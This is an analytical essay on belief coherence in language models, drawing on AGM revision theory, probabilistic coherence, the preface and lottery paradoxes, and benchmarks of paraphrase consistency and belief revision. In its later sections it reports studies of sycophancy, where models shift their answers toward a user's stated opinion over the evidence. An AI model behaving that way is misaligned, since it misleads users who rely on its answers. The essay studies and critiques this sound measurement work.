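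A person with the same uncertainty would average the three views and answer 21, 25 and 46 percent, which is coherent. A tester can approach the same averages by having the software pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities and averaging the answers over many runs, although single answers will conflict even more often. So in Goldstein's own example, the incoherent answers come from a coherent state.

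The argument also assumes that token probabilities respect the meanings of sentences, which they don't always do. Goldstein cites the "reversal curse", where a model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" couldn't name the first woman in space. And the argument assumes that the model is unsure which number to give, so it wouldn't apply to a model that put nearly all its probability on the averaged answer. Goldstein thinks such a model is unlikely, because training text is varied and training discourages extreme predictions. But developers also train models to give correct answers, and many models now reason at length before they answer. In separate experiments by Filbry and colleagues, reasoning models worked out some Bayesian probabilities exactly, so "never" seems too strong.

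Goldstein's second argument concerns what beliefs do. People act by combining beliefs with desires, but a language model picks a token because it is probable, not because anything desirable will follow. When people are incoherent, psychologists can usually explain it as a bias that distorts an otherwise fairly coherent set of beliefs. For a language model, he argues, the token probabilities explain both coherent and incoherent answers without mentioning belief. He therefore rejects both the credences of Hofweber and colleagues and the internal representations of Herrmann and Levinstein.

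This last step is doubtful because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a system's training goal doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, and they came to track the truth as a by-product. Predicting text may likewise require keeping track of what is true. Goldstein himself allows that a model could in principle contain credences and desires that jointly control its token probabilities.

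### Beliefs that belong to a character or a conversation

Goldstein's results apply to questions asked in separate sessions. If a model has answered 30 percent for A and 40 percent for B in the same conversation, both numbers are in its context, and a capable model can then answer 70 percent for "A or B". He therefore distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context, which lasts for only one conversation. Murray Shanahan and colleagues, whom he cites, similarly regard a model as a role-playing device that takes on different characters in response to different prompts and has no fixed psychology of its own.

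On this view, the belief set K depends on the context, so K(c) denotes the model's beliefs in context c. Adding a report of A to the context gives a new set, K(c + A), and the AGM postulates constrain how it may differ from K(c). They don't require K(c) to agree with the beliefs K(d) in a different conversation d, just as they don't require two people to agree.

The index removes many apparent contradictions. A model that defends a policy for one user and attacks it for another, as each asked, hasn't contradicted itself. The index helps much less when two people ask a model the same plain question and get opposite answers. One of them has been told something false, whichever character gave the answer. A standard of truthfulness for a product that millions of people use has to apply across conversations, even if the model's beliefs differ between them.

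### What rewording tests measure

If a model has one set of beliefs, its answers shouldn't depend on changes in wording that keep the meaning. Early models did badly on this. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues released ParaRel, a benchmark of paraphrased factual queries, and found that BERT made different predictions for queries with the same meaning. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, gave models two labelled sentences and swapped their order, keeping the labels. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from the other, a large version of RoBERTa kept its answer 64 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for people. On another task, a small model was perfectly consistent because it answered "equivalent" to everything.

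Later models still change their answers when questions are reworded. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that most models' answers to benchmark questions varied with the wording, and that the steadier models were often less accurate. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, using settings that minimize randomness. Rewording typically changed a model's overall accuracy by no more than five percentage points, but grades on individual questions changed much more. For up to 23 percent of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all wordings. Up to 47 percent of sets of paraphrases received conflicting grades.

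These numbers need some care because some paraphrases may have changed the meaning of the question. Human annotators agreed that 92 to 98 percent of a sample of paraphrases meant exactly the same thing as the original. That is a good rate, but if 4 percent of paraphrases were flawed and each set contained five, about 18 percent of sets would include a flawed one. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checking left their conclusions unchanged.

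Some of the changes weren't contradictions either, because a model that declines to answer one version of a question hasn't contradicted its answer to another. GPT-3.5's grade changed on 21.8 percent of one set of factual questions. It was right on 9.1 percent in the original wording and on 6.8 percent by majority vote, so at most 15.9 percent of the questions could have changed to or from a correct answer. The other changes, on at least 5.9 percent of the questions, were between a wrong answer and no real attempt.

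Faghih and colleagues also found that models often answered at least one wording correctly after getting others wrong. They take this as a sign that the model has the knowledge but retrieves it unreliably. For yes-or-no questions this inference would be weak, since guessing at random on five wordings would produce at least one right answer 97 percent of the time. It is stronger for questions with many possible answers, where lucky guesses are rare. If they are right, the model's information is stable, and the wording of a question affects only whether the model retrieves it. But a model may hold separate information for different languages, since studies surveyed by Novikova and colleagues found that models also give different facts and medical advice in different languages.

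Paraphrase benchmarks resemble tests of the AGM postulate of Extensionality, but they reword questions instead of new information. They also use sentences with the same meaning, whereas Extensionality covers logically equivalent sentences. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same situation, but they are logically equivalent only if the tester adds a rule about left and right. Sentences can also be logically equivalent without being paraphrases. If "closed" means "not open", then "it is sunny" is logically equivalent to "it is sunny, and the restaurant is either open or closed".

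Faghih and colleagues graded factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which requires an answer key. This grading also hides some inconsistency. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital under one wording of the question and Melbourne under another, both answers are graded incorrect and count as agreeing. A tester without ground truth would compare the answers with each other and catch the contradiction.

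### Whether equivalent sentences always deserve the same response

Some logicians reject Extensionality. Franz Berto's *Simple Hyperintensional Belief Revision* (2019) develops a logic in which two logically equivalent pieces of news can lead to different beliefs. "Hyperintensional" means sensitive to differences between sentences that are true in the same possible worlds. Berto keeps ordinary possible worlds but adds an account of what each sentence is about. The two sentences about the sun are true in the same worlds, but only one is also about the restaurant. Someone who hears the one that mentions the restaurant might wonder whether it is open, and could reasonably revise her beliefs differently.

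There is also a practical reason to relax the postulate. Mathematical theorems are true in every possible world, so under a broad definition of equivalence, learning a hard theorem should have the same effect as learning that 1 + 1 = 2. No limited agent can recognize every equivalence, and it would be odd to call a model incoherent for missing one that took mathematicians a century to find.

A defender of Extensionality can reply that a logic that permits such differences describes limited agents and doesn't show that the differences are rational. But the dispute matters little for most rewording tests, because a good paraphrase has the same subject matter as the original and any competent speaker can see that the two are equivalent. Berto's objection is a reason to test with plain paraphrases rather than unusual logical equivalents.

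### Dutch books across conversations and within them

Filbry and colleagues compared the same models' coherence in separate sessions and in a single conversation. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B, none of them among today's leading models, for the probabilities of future events. Ten scenarios paired an event with its negation, ten contained six events that each included the next, and ten contained two wordings of one question. A model failed a scenario if its answers allowed a Dutch book.

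When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in separate sessions, the failure rate was above 50 percent for almost every combination of model and scenario type. Gemini gave a 35 percent chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88 percent chance that it would not. It rated Nvidia's share price as more likely to close below $140 at some point in 2026 than below $150. When the related questions were asked in one conversation, with the earlier answers still in the context, Gemini failed only 10 percent of the scenarios and Gemma failed one in 30. Qwen also improved markedly.

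The rates for separate sessions probably overstate the problem, because any deviation, however small, counted as a failure. The temperature was 0.7, so chance alone would produce some failures. If a model answered 5 percent on half its runs and 10 percent on the other half, two runs of the same question would differ half the time. Also, not all the paired questions were equivalent. One pair asked whether courts would "block" restrictions on postal voting and whether they would "strike down" the restrictions. Qwen gave 70 and 60 percent, and both answers could be right, because a court can temporarily suspend a rule without striking it down. Chance and loose wording are less plausible explanations for a gap as large as Gemini's on Taiwan.

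Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply elementary rules of probability but lack a persistent representation shared across conversations. The first claim is well supported. The second fits the idea that beliefs belong to a conversation, though there are other explanations. Changes of character are an unlikely explanation for the contradictions, because every session opened with the same instruction casting the model as an expert predictor of future events. If each session had its own set of beliefs, changing the question was enough to change that set.

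A model can also easily be coherent within a conversation without having had a settled opinion beforehand. If it has answered 35 percent for a blockade of Taiwan, it can subtract to get 65 percent for no blockade. If another conversation began with the negated question and the model answered 88 percent, it could then answer 12 percent for a blockade. Each conversation would be coherent, but the probability it gave for a blockade would differ by 23 points depending on which question came first.

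Repeated sampling could help decide between the explanations. A tester could open many conversations with the question about a blockade and many with its negation, and record only the first answer in each. If the weights hold one credence and the answers are noisy reports of it, the two averages should add up to about 100 percent, and averages over other wordings should agree with them. If the averages stay incoherent however many sessions the tester runs, the wording is helping to create the credence, and the weights contain only dispositions to form one. The result might differ by subject, since a model could have a firm belief about the capital of France but form one about Taiwan only when asked.

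Filbry and colleagues recommend that AI systems doing scientific work keep an explicit record of beliefs that carries over between conversations. It is then fairly clear where the system's beliefs are, since developers can read the record, check it for contradictions and see how each new result changes it. The tester would be examining the whole system, which might stay consistent across sessions even if the model contradicts itself.

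## Whether a truthful model must accept everything its beliefs entail

Together, the Closure and Consistency postulates cover everything that an agent's beliefs entail. Testers check far less, usually asking about two or three related claims at a time. Novikova and colleagues found that consistency metrics typically compare pairs of outputs. Philosophers also disagree about whether it is reasonable to require agents to satisfy both postulates, since an agent that is right about almost everything can have good grounds for violating at least one of them.

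### Contradictions that no pair of claims reveals

Suppose a model says yes to three claims:

- p: Sydney is the capital of Australia.
- If p, then q: if Sydney is the capital, the Australian parliament meets in Sydney.
- Not-q: the Australian parliament doesn't meet in Sydney.

Any two of these can be true together. The first and second are both true if Sydney is the capital and parliament meets there. The first and third are both true if Sydney is the capital but parliament meets elsewhere. The second and third are both true in the actual world. The three can't all be true together, but a tester who compared only pairs would find no inconsistency.

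Much larger sets can behave the same way. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove that for any N of at least 3 there are N(N − 1)/2 claims, any two of which are consistent, but which are not all consistent together. Their proof uses graph colouring, but the idea can be shown with ten people who work in nine offices. For each of the 45 pairs of people, a model outputs the claim that the two have different offices. The claims can't all be true, because there are only nine offices, but if any one is removed, the other 44 could all be true.

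Checking a whole set for consistency is hard because each extra basic sentence doubles the number of possible worlds. Deciding whether some world makes every sentence in the set true is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The same is true of exact AGM revision. Solver programs handle many large cases quickly, but someone must first translate the claims into logic. A tester who relies on a language model's judgment instead needs 4,950 calls just to compare every pair among 100 claims, and those claims can form about 10³⁰ groups.

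The permitted answers determine whether a model can fail to accept a consequence without contradicting itself. If it may answer only yes or no, it can't withhold belief from q without denying q, so every such failure is also a contradiction. If it may also answer "can't tell", it can accept p and "if p, then q" but have no view on q, which violates Closure but isn't a contradiction.

### What tests of entailment have found

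Early researchers tried to repair contradictions as well as count them. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) put yes-or-no questions about 85 kinds of animals and plants to a small question-answering model. It also compiled 2,612 weighted rules, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". A solver then changed the model's answers to minimize the total weight of broken rules and overridden answers. Among rules whose condition the model accepted, the share its answers satisfied rose from 72.5 to 96.0 percent. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed truths and accepted falsehoods, also rose from 69.3 to 85.8 on 12,525 labelled facts.

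This is weaker evidence than it looks that making beliefs coherent makes them true, because the researchers had checked the rules for factual correctness. They also used the rules to extend a smaller number of hand-made labels into the full answer key, so an answer that the solver changed to fit the rules was likely to match the key as well. The solver also sometimes made answers worse. For example, the model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver changed that answer because rats have tails and catch mice.

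In a later system, the rules came from the model itself. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) asked a model to explain why each answer to a multiple-choice question might be true, and then asked whether it believed each step of the explanation. This produced a network of more than 350 statements per question, and a solver then removed conflicts from it. On three sets of questions, consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, to about 96 percent. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 79.4 to 79.9 percent on one set, from 74.0 to 75.0 on another and from 80.2 to 80.0 on the third. This experiment and BeliefBank's used different models and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that BeliefBank's gain came more from its rules than from coherence.

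Consistency rates also need a baseline. "If p, then q" holds in three of the four combinations of truth values for p and q, so a model that answered at random would satisfy it 75 percent of the time. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, correct for this with the score

(s − c) / (1 − c),

where s is the probability that the model satisfies a constraint and c is the probability of satisfying it by chance. A 90 percent success rate on "if p, then q" is then worth only 0.6. They applied the score to the next-token predictions of pre-trained models, using constraints based on negation, mutual exclusion and consistency. The models did poorly, and larger ones satisfied some constraints less often than smaller ones. On the view of Hofweber and colleagues, purely pre-trained models have no beliefs, so these failures may say little about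 the chatbots people use.

Chatbots and reasoning models have failed such tests too. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked 12 models to compare every pair in a set, for example by saying which of two things came first. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, its answers form a cycle even though no two of them conflict. The inconsistency score is based on the smallest number of comparisons whose reversal would remove every cycle. Finding that number exactly is NP-complete, so Lin and colleagues used an approximation that can overstate it. On 20 items from ancient history, DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.5 percent, GPT-4o 13.7 percent and a large Qwen3 model 57.1 percent. Developers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones.

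Another of their experiments comes closer to testing Closure, because the prompt contained premises that settled every question. The models had to work out the relative positions of places on an invented map. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 made no mistakes when given each place's coordinates. When the prompt instead gave each place's distance and direction from the previous one, GPT-4o got about 72 percent of the comparisons wrong and DeepSeek-R1 about 26 percent. The smaller reasoning model o4-mini made no mistakes in one direction and got about 3 percent wrong in the other. The same conclusions follow from both descriptions, but the second requires many more steps. Failures like GPT-4o's seem to reflect limited reasoning and are poor evidence that a model holds contradictory opinions.

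For larger sets of claims, He and colleagues gave models 24 to 32 factual claims with two to six planted contradictions and asked for the largest consistent subset. Claude Opus 4.6 kept only 57 percent of the claims it should have kept. The researchers then had a program ask the model about smaller groups of claims, narrow each conflict to a minimal set of clashing claims, and delete just enough claims to remove the conflicts. This raised the share to 97 percent. On a second dataset, where the conflicts were often simpler, Opus did slightly better without the program. A model can evidently detect that a set of claims is inconsistent without being able to identify which claims conflict.

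These results are limited as evidence about belief. The models judged claims that someone else supplied. Each planted contradiction in the first dataset involved only two claims, so the experiment didn't test conflicts like the one about Sydney. He and colleagues accepted any smallest repair as correct, so a model wasn't penalized for deleting the true claim in a contradictory pair.

### The preface paradox

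In 1965 David Makinson described a writer who believes every claim in her book but says in the preface that it surely contains mistakes. Each of her beliefs is reasonable, but they can't all be true.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 independent claims and rightly has a credence of 0.99 in each. The probability that all of them are true is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

and about ten are probably false. An accurate model should therefore be nearly certain that it has made at least one false claim. If it says so, its 1,001 statements are inconsistent. If it obeys Closure, it must also accept that all 1,000 claims are true, which it has every reason to think false.

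None of the ways to restore consistency is attractive. The model could withdraw its admission that at least one of its 1,000 claims is false, but it has more reason to believe that than any of the claims. It could withdraw one of the claims, but the other 999 and the admission together entail that the withdrawn claim is false, so under Closure the model would have to deny a claim to which it gives a credence of 0.99. Or it could suspend judgment on everything, and give up about 990 truths to avoid ten falsehoods.

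The modest argument for coherence testing still holds, because the 1,001 statements do contain an error. But the model already believed that they did, and the inconsistency doesn't show that it should have believed anything different.

### Thresholds and the lottery

One response is that believing a claim just means having a credence in it at or above some threshold, such as 0.95. On this view, an agent should believe each claim in the book and also that one of them is false, and it should reject Closure.

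The lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961, shows that a threshold can produce contradictions even when none of the evidence is doubtful. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. The credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.999, so an agent with a threshold of 0.95 believes of each ticket that it will lose, but also believes that one will win. A large enough lottery produces the same contradiction at any threshold below 1.

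However, a threshold doesn't excuse every failed check. If A entails B, B is at least as probable as A, so an agent that believes A must also believe B. With several premises, the uncertainties can add up. Suppose a model has credence 0.9 both in p and in "p is false or q is true". Its credence in q can be as low as 0.8. With a threshold of 0.85, it can believe both premises and answer "can't tell" about q, but it must not answer "no".

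The size of an inconsistent set matters in the same way. If n claims can't all be true, the amounts by which a coherent agent's probabilities for them fall short of 1 must add up to at least 1, so the agent can't give every claim a probability above 1 − 1/n. For three claims, that limit is two-thirds. If a model's threshold for belief is higher, it can't coherently believe all three claims about Sydney. At a threshold of 0.99, a coherent agent can believe every claim in an inconsistent set only if the set has at least 100 claims.

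A tester who accepts the threshold view should therefore count contradictions among two or three claims as faults, score "can't tell" more leniently when a conclusion depends on several premises, and give little weight to a contradiction that appears only across hundreds of claims. Checks on a few claims at a time are fairer and easier to run, but they miss conflicts that involve a moderate number of claims, such as the one about the offices.

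### Leitgeb's stability theory

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb found a way to keep both a threshold and Closure. He starts with the strongest proposition an agent believes, which is true in exactly the worlds that the agent hasn't ruled out. This proposition must be stable, meaning that its probability stays above one half whatever the agent learns that is compatible with it. The agent believes whatever follows from this proposition. When there are finitely many worlds, a proposition with probability below 1 is stable exactly when each world where it is true is more probable than all the worlds where it is false combined.

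Suppose the beachgoer gives the world "sunny and open" a probability of 0.70, "cloudy and open" 0.20, "sunny and closed" 0.07 and "cloudy and closed" 0.03. "Sunny and open" is stable because 0.70 is more than the 0.30 left for the other worlds. If she adopts it as her strongest belief, she believes exactly the statements with a probability of at least 0.70, and anything that follows from these statements is also among them. "Open" is a weaker stable proposition, because its least probable world has a probability of 0.20, which is more than the 0.10 left for the worlds outside it. "Sunny or open" is weaker still, and it is stable because 0.07 is more than 0.03. Together, the stable propositions give the same Grove ranking that governed her revisions earlier, so Leitgeb's theory also connects credences with the AGM postulates.

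The drawback is that she can't choose her threshold in advance, because it depends on her credences and on which possibilities she distinguishes. In the fair lottery, if she asks which ticket will win, each of the 1,000 outcomes has the same probability. Ruling out one outcome would leave the others no more probable than the one she excluded, so she can't believe that any particular ticket will lose. But if she asks only whether ticket 7 will win, there are two possibilities, with probabilities 0.001 and 0.999, and she may believe that it will lose.

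The preface case restricts belief more severely. If the agent distinguishes every combination of true and false among the 1,000 claims, the only stable proposition with a probability below 1 is that at least one of them is true. She therefore cannot believe any individual claim, although each has a probability of 0.99. Leitgeb suggests that an author really believes only that the vast majority of the book's claims are true. That belief is stable if, for example, the agent considers only whether at least 970 are true.

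So a model that fails checks across separate sessions may not be at fault. Each question can bring its own set of possibilities, so the model may say in one session that ticket 7 will lose and decline to say so in another, where it is asked who will win. A failure within one conversation about one question is harder to excuse. The theory preserves Closure, but a model that followed it would often have to answer "can't tell" when it is 99 percent sure of the answer, and users would probably find it less helpful.

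### Commitments and clutter

Isaac Levi reads the belief set as a set of commitments, so an agent can be committed to a consequence it fails to recognize. Someone who accepts the rules of arithmetic is committed to the right answer to a long multiplication before working it out. On this reading, GPT-4o's mistakes on the map would be failures to fulfil a commitment, and they would not show whether it had any false beliefs to begin with.

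On this view, a tester should follow up a failed check by showing the model its premises and asking about the conclusion again. The model can then accept the conclusion or withdraw a premise, and either response would meet its commitments. It has clearly failed only if it keeps the premises and still rejects the conclusion. This procedure also separates slips from persistent contradictions, but the second answer no longer shows what the model would tell a user who asked only about the conclusion.

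Levi avoids the preface paradox by reserving full belief for claims that the agent treats as settled, with a credence of 1, so a claim held at 0.99 doesn't count. This would limit testing, because Closure wouldn't apply to most of what a model tells people, which would lie outside its belief set.

Gilbert Harman objected in 1986 that people shouldn't clutter their minds with trivial consequences of what they believe. A beachgoer who believes the sun will shine would waste time and memory by inferring that either the sun will shine or the restaurant has burned down. Harman also held that rules of logic are not rules for changing one's mind. If someone believes p and "if p, then q", but q is absurd, the sensible response may be to stop believing p.

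The clutter objection explains why a model need not volunteer every consequence of its beliefs. It is weaker when a tester asks about a consequence directly, because the question makes that consequence relevant and the model doesn't have to store its answer. The effort of working out the answer may still excuse the model if the consequence is a hard theorem, but not if it is a simple inference like the one about Sydney.

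Harman's second point is a stronger objection to tests that prescribe the answer. In the 2023 system, the model falsely believed that a river delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water, but it correctly denied that river deltas are reservoirs that could always provide fresh water. The solver restored consistency by changing the one correct answer. A test that marked "yes" as correct for the third answer, because it follows from the other two, would have rewarded the same mistake. It is safer to record that the three answers conflict without deciding which one to reject.

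Accepting a consequence is also different from telling someone about it. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues that valid conclusions from true premises can still mislead, because people draw inferences that logic doesn't support. Suppose a model correctly believes that a restaurant is open, and tells a tourist that the restaurant is open or has burned down. The statement is true, but the tourist will probably conclude there may have been a fire. A truthful model should agree with the statement if asked, but it has good reason not to volunteer it.

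### Containing a contradiction

Under Closure and classical logic, a model with one pair of contradictory beliefs is committed to every sentence in the language. A tester who scored the whole belief set would therefore have to give a model with one contradiction the same score as a model with thousands. Paraconsistent logics avoid this because in them a contradiction does not entail every sentence.

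*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) combines such a logic with a language model. A reasoning program handles the logic and queries the model only about basic claims. It prompts the model twice for each claim, once to verify it and once to refute it. The model may do one, both or neither. In the paper's example, the model can neither verify nor refute that the discovery of America occurred in 1492, because views differ on who discovered America. If the model both verifies and refutes a claim, the program records a contradiction about that claim and continues to reason about others.

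In scoring, this distinguishes a model that contradicts itself from one that has no opinion, and it limits what follows from each contradiction. Allen and colleagues use Richard Angell's logic of analytic containment, which also doesn't allow inferring "A or B" from A alone, so it never produces the sentence about the fire and avoids much of Harman's clutter.

However, they prove only that the program's inferences remain valid when a model supplies the basic judgments, not that those judgments are true. Later answers also agree because the program stores the model's first verdict on each claim and reuses it instead of querying the model again. And the logic doesn't solve the preface paradox, because it still allows a reasoner to join separate claims into one. A model that verified each of the 1,000 claims would still have to accept that all of them are true.

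## Whether models revise their beliefs as the theory demands

The AGM postulate called Success requires an agent to believe whatever it learns, so a model that agrees with everything its users tell it satisfies the postulate perfectly. If one user tells this model that the capital of Australia is Sydney and another tells it Melbourne, it accepts each claim, gives up whatever conflicts with it and stays consistent within each conversation. A high score on Success may therefore measure only what researchers call sycophancy, which is agreement with users at the expense of the evidence.

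### The dispute over Success

The Success postulate makes sense because belief revision assumes that new information is correct beyond any doubt, while older beliefs may be mistaken or out of date, as *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (2021) explains. Users' messages aren't guaranteed to be correct. A tester can stipulate in the prompt that the report is true, but then the test shows only whether the model follows the stipulation, not how it treats a real user who is wrong about Australia.

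Even a true report can be an exception. Suppose a user says, "You think the restaurant is open, but it's closed." If the model accepts the correction, it no longer thinks the restaurant is open, so the user's full sentence is now false and a rational model should deny it. Camargo notes that AGM doesn't cover facts that the revision itself brings about. People often phrase corrections this way, so a tester should tell the model only that the restaurant is closed.

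### Revision that may refuse its input

Logicians have developed forms of revision without Success. In credibility-limited revision, the agent has a set C of credible sentences and accepts a report only if it belongs to C:

K∘A = K\*A if A ∈ C, and K∘A = K otherwise.

*Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) studies operators of this sort, for which Consistency holds but Success may not. We can picture C as a limit on Grove's ranking of worlds. The beachgoer ranked "cloudy and closed" last of her four worlds, at rank 3. If she takes nothing beyond rank 2 seriously, she will believe a report that it is cloudy, or a report that the restaurant is closed. But she will reject a report that both are true, because the only world that fits it is at rank 3.

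This gives a tester two new checks that don't need an answer key. First, a model that rejects a report must keep giving the same answers as before. If a user says Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model disagrees but then places the parliament in Sydney, it has neither accepted the report nor properly rejected it. Second, a model that accepts "A and B" from a source must also be willing to accept A alone from that source, since any world that makes the longer report credible also makes the shorter one credible.

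In selective revision, an agent that receives a report A may accept only part of it. The agent revises its beliefs by f(A), which is usually something that follows from A. If a passer-by says that the restaurant is closed because its owner has won the lottery and moved to Monaco, the beachgoer might believe only that it is closed. In *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023), an agent that receives a report of middling credibility stops believing the report's negation but doesn't adopt the report itself. A chatbot that did this would change its answer from "no" to "can't tell", which is often a good reply to a plausible user who contradicts it.

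These rules are too permissive in the other direction, because a model that rejects every report that conflicts with its beliefs satisfies credibility-limited revision, just as a sycophantic model satisfies Success. To catch both, the tester has to vary the source, for example by attributing the same forecast to the national weather service and to a stranger who admits to guessing. The model should revise its belief more readily when the forecast comes from the weather service. The tester therefore needs to know which sources are reliable, which is a form of ground truth, though usually easier to get than the truth of the claim.

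### Treating an opinion as evidence

A Bayesian can avoid the dispute by being careful about what the agent has learned. When a user asserts p, the model learns that the user said p, and it can be certain of this without believing p. Its credence in p should then change by

posterior odds = prior odds × P(user says p, if p is true) / P(user says p, if p is false).

Suppose a user is 20 times as likely to say that a restaurant is closed if it is closed than if it is open. A model with a credence of 10 percent that it is closed has prior odds of 1 to 9, so the user's statement should move it to 20 to 9, or 69 percent. If the same user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model's prior odds are 1 to 9,999, the same factor of 20 raises its credence to only 0.2 percent. The factor should be smaller in this case, because Sydney is a common mistake.

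Repeating a claim should do little to change a model's belief in it. A user who wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably say so again when challenged, so the second assertion is nearly as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. If a model rejects the claim twice and accepts it the third time, and the user has added no reason, the model is responding to something other than evidence.

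Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) based a test on this idea in *BASIL*. They gave models a piece of evidence about an uncertain matter, such as how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral, and asked for a probability. They then asked again, adding that either a named third person or the user ("I believe") thought the outcome would occur. A model that changes its probability as much for the third person as for the user may be treating opinions as evidence, so only the extra change for the user counts as sycophancy.

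All six models with reported results moved further in response to the user's opinion than to a third person's. When asked directly for a probability, Llama 3.2 3B shifted its log odds by an extra 0.62, which would take a credence from 50 to 65 percent if the logarithms are natural. The extra shift was about 0.07 for both GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, or roughly two percentage points. GPT-4o mini's log odds rose by 0.40 between the plain question and the version with the user's opinion, but 0.32 of that rise also appeared with the third person's opinion. A test without this third-person control would have attributed the whole rise to sycophancy.

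The control is imperfect because a user who took part in the negotiation may know more about it than a stranger, in which case the user's "I believe" deserves more weight. Atwell and colleagues also suspect that quoting a single outside opinion hints that the user shares it, which would make their measure of sycophancy too low.

The other measure compares the model's answer with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own stated probabilities. The user's opinion generally increased the error when the model was already over-reacting to the evidence and reduced it when the model was under-reacting, so sycophancy sometimes brought a model closer to the right answer by accident. However, the Bayesian target accounts for the evidence but not the opinion, which means a model that sensibly gives the opinion some weight can look less rational than one that ignores it. This seems to conflict with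 the premise that an opinion is evidence, so the comparison with the third person deserves more trust.

### AGM-Bench

*AGM-Bench* (2026) is the first benchmark built on AGM theory. Its 2,400 synthetic reasoning scenarios of controlled complexity cover six postulates, under the names Success, Consistency, Inclusion, Vacuity, Extensionality and Preservation, along with the Darwiche-Pearl postulates for repeated revision. All seven models tested satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates but systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. Under repeated revision, they held on to retracted information and gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect.

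The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models, but their performance declined faster as revisions accumulated. This is weak evidence that reasoning itself harms performance over long sequences, because both models are old by now and a model with a higher starting score has more room to decline.

The high scores on Success are hard to interpret because a sensible model would behave the same way as a sycophantic one. In an invented scenario, a model has no knowledge of its own to weigh against the report, so accepting it is usually right.

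The failures also need careful interpretation, because two of the names don't have their usual meanings. *AGM-Bench* describes Inclusion as minimal change. The original postulate limits only what an agent may add to its beliefs. It places no limit on the agent when new information contradicts those beliefs, so a failure on contradictory information can't violate it.

Preservation is sometimes another name for Vacuity, as *Revisable Justified Belief* (2015) notes. *AGM-Bench* lists the two separately and explains Preservation as the stability of unrelated beliefs, which is much closer to Parikh's relevance condition. Under full meet revision, an agent gives up nearly all its old beliefs when new information contradicts them. Such an agent would fail the benchmark's Preservation test while satisfying all eight AGM postulates. Testing for such losses is still a good idea, but the reason to do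 so is the relevance condition, which doesn't follow from the AGM postulates.

A perfect score may even be impossible, because Parikh's condition conflicts with the Darwiche-Pearl postulates. A benchmark can avoid the conflict by leaving out sequences like the one about the clouds and the restaurant. If it includes them and scores both requirements strictly, no agent can satisfy both.

### Withdrawing the reason for a belief

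In 2024, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues released Belief-R, which tests whether models revise their conclusions at the right moments. It adds premises that may or may not call for withdrawing an earlier conclusion. They tested about 30 models and found that most struggled to revise appropriately. Models that were good at updating often did worse when no update was needed. The models are obsolete, but this trade-off is a reason to score both kinds of case.

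Belief-R draws on the way people suppress earlier inferences, which doesn't fit easily with AGM. Suppose people hear that if it is sunny, Ana goes to the beach restaurant, and that it is sunny. They conclude that she goes. When they then hear that if the restaurant is open, Ana goes there, many hesitate, because it might be closed. Yet the new sentence contradicts nothing they believed, so AGM's Vacuity postulate requires them to keep the conclusion. A defender of AGM can say that they never fully believed the first conditional. Either way, a test that rewards hesitation here applies a different standard from the AGM postulates.

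*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, by Bumjin Park, Jiyu Lim and Jaesik Choi, gives a cleaner test. In its simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The answer should still be B, because B has the highest score. In a matching set of cases, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

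Ten open-weight models all answered the initial question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right on average 93.1 percent of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7 percent when it should stand. Many apparently gave up the conclusion because they had lost one reason for it. Llama 3.1 8B kept 91 percent of the answers it should have kept, while Qwen3 14B kept 17 percent.

Park and colleagues also adapted three older datasets: bAbI, which requires tracking a changing story, and FOLIO and ProofWriter, which require logical inference. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The models either answered directly or wrote a brief reason first.

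| Task | Before withdrawal | Should stand, direct | Should change, direct | Should stand, with reason | Should change, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

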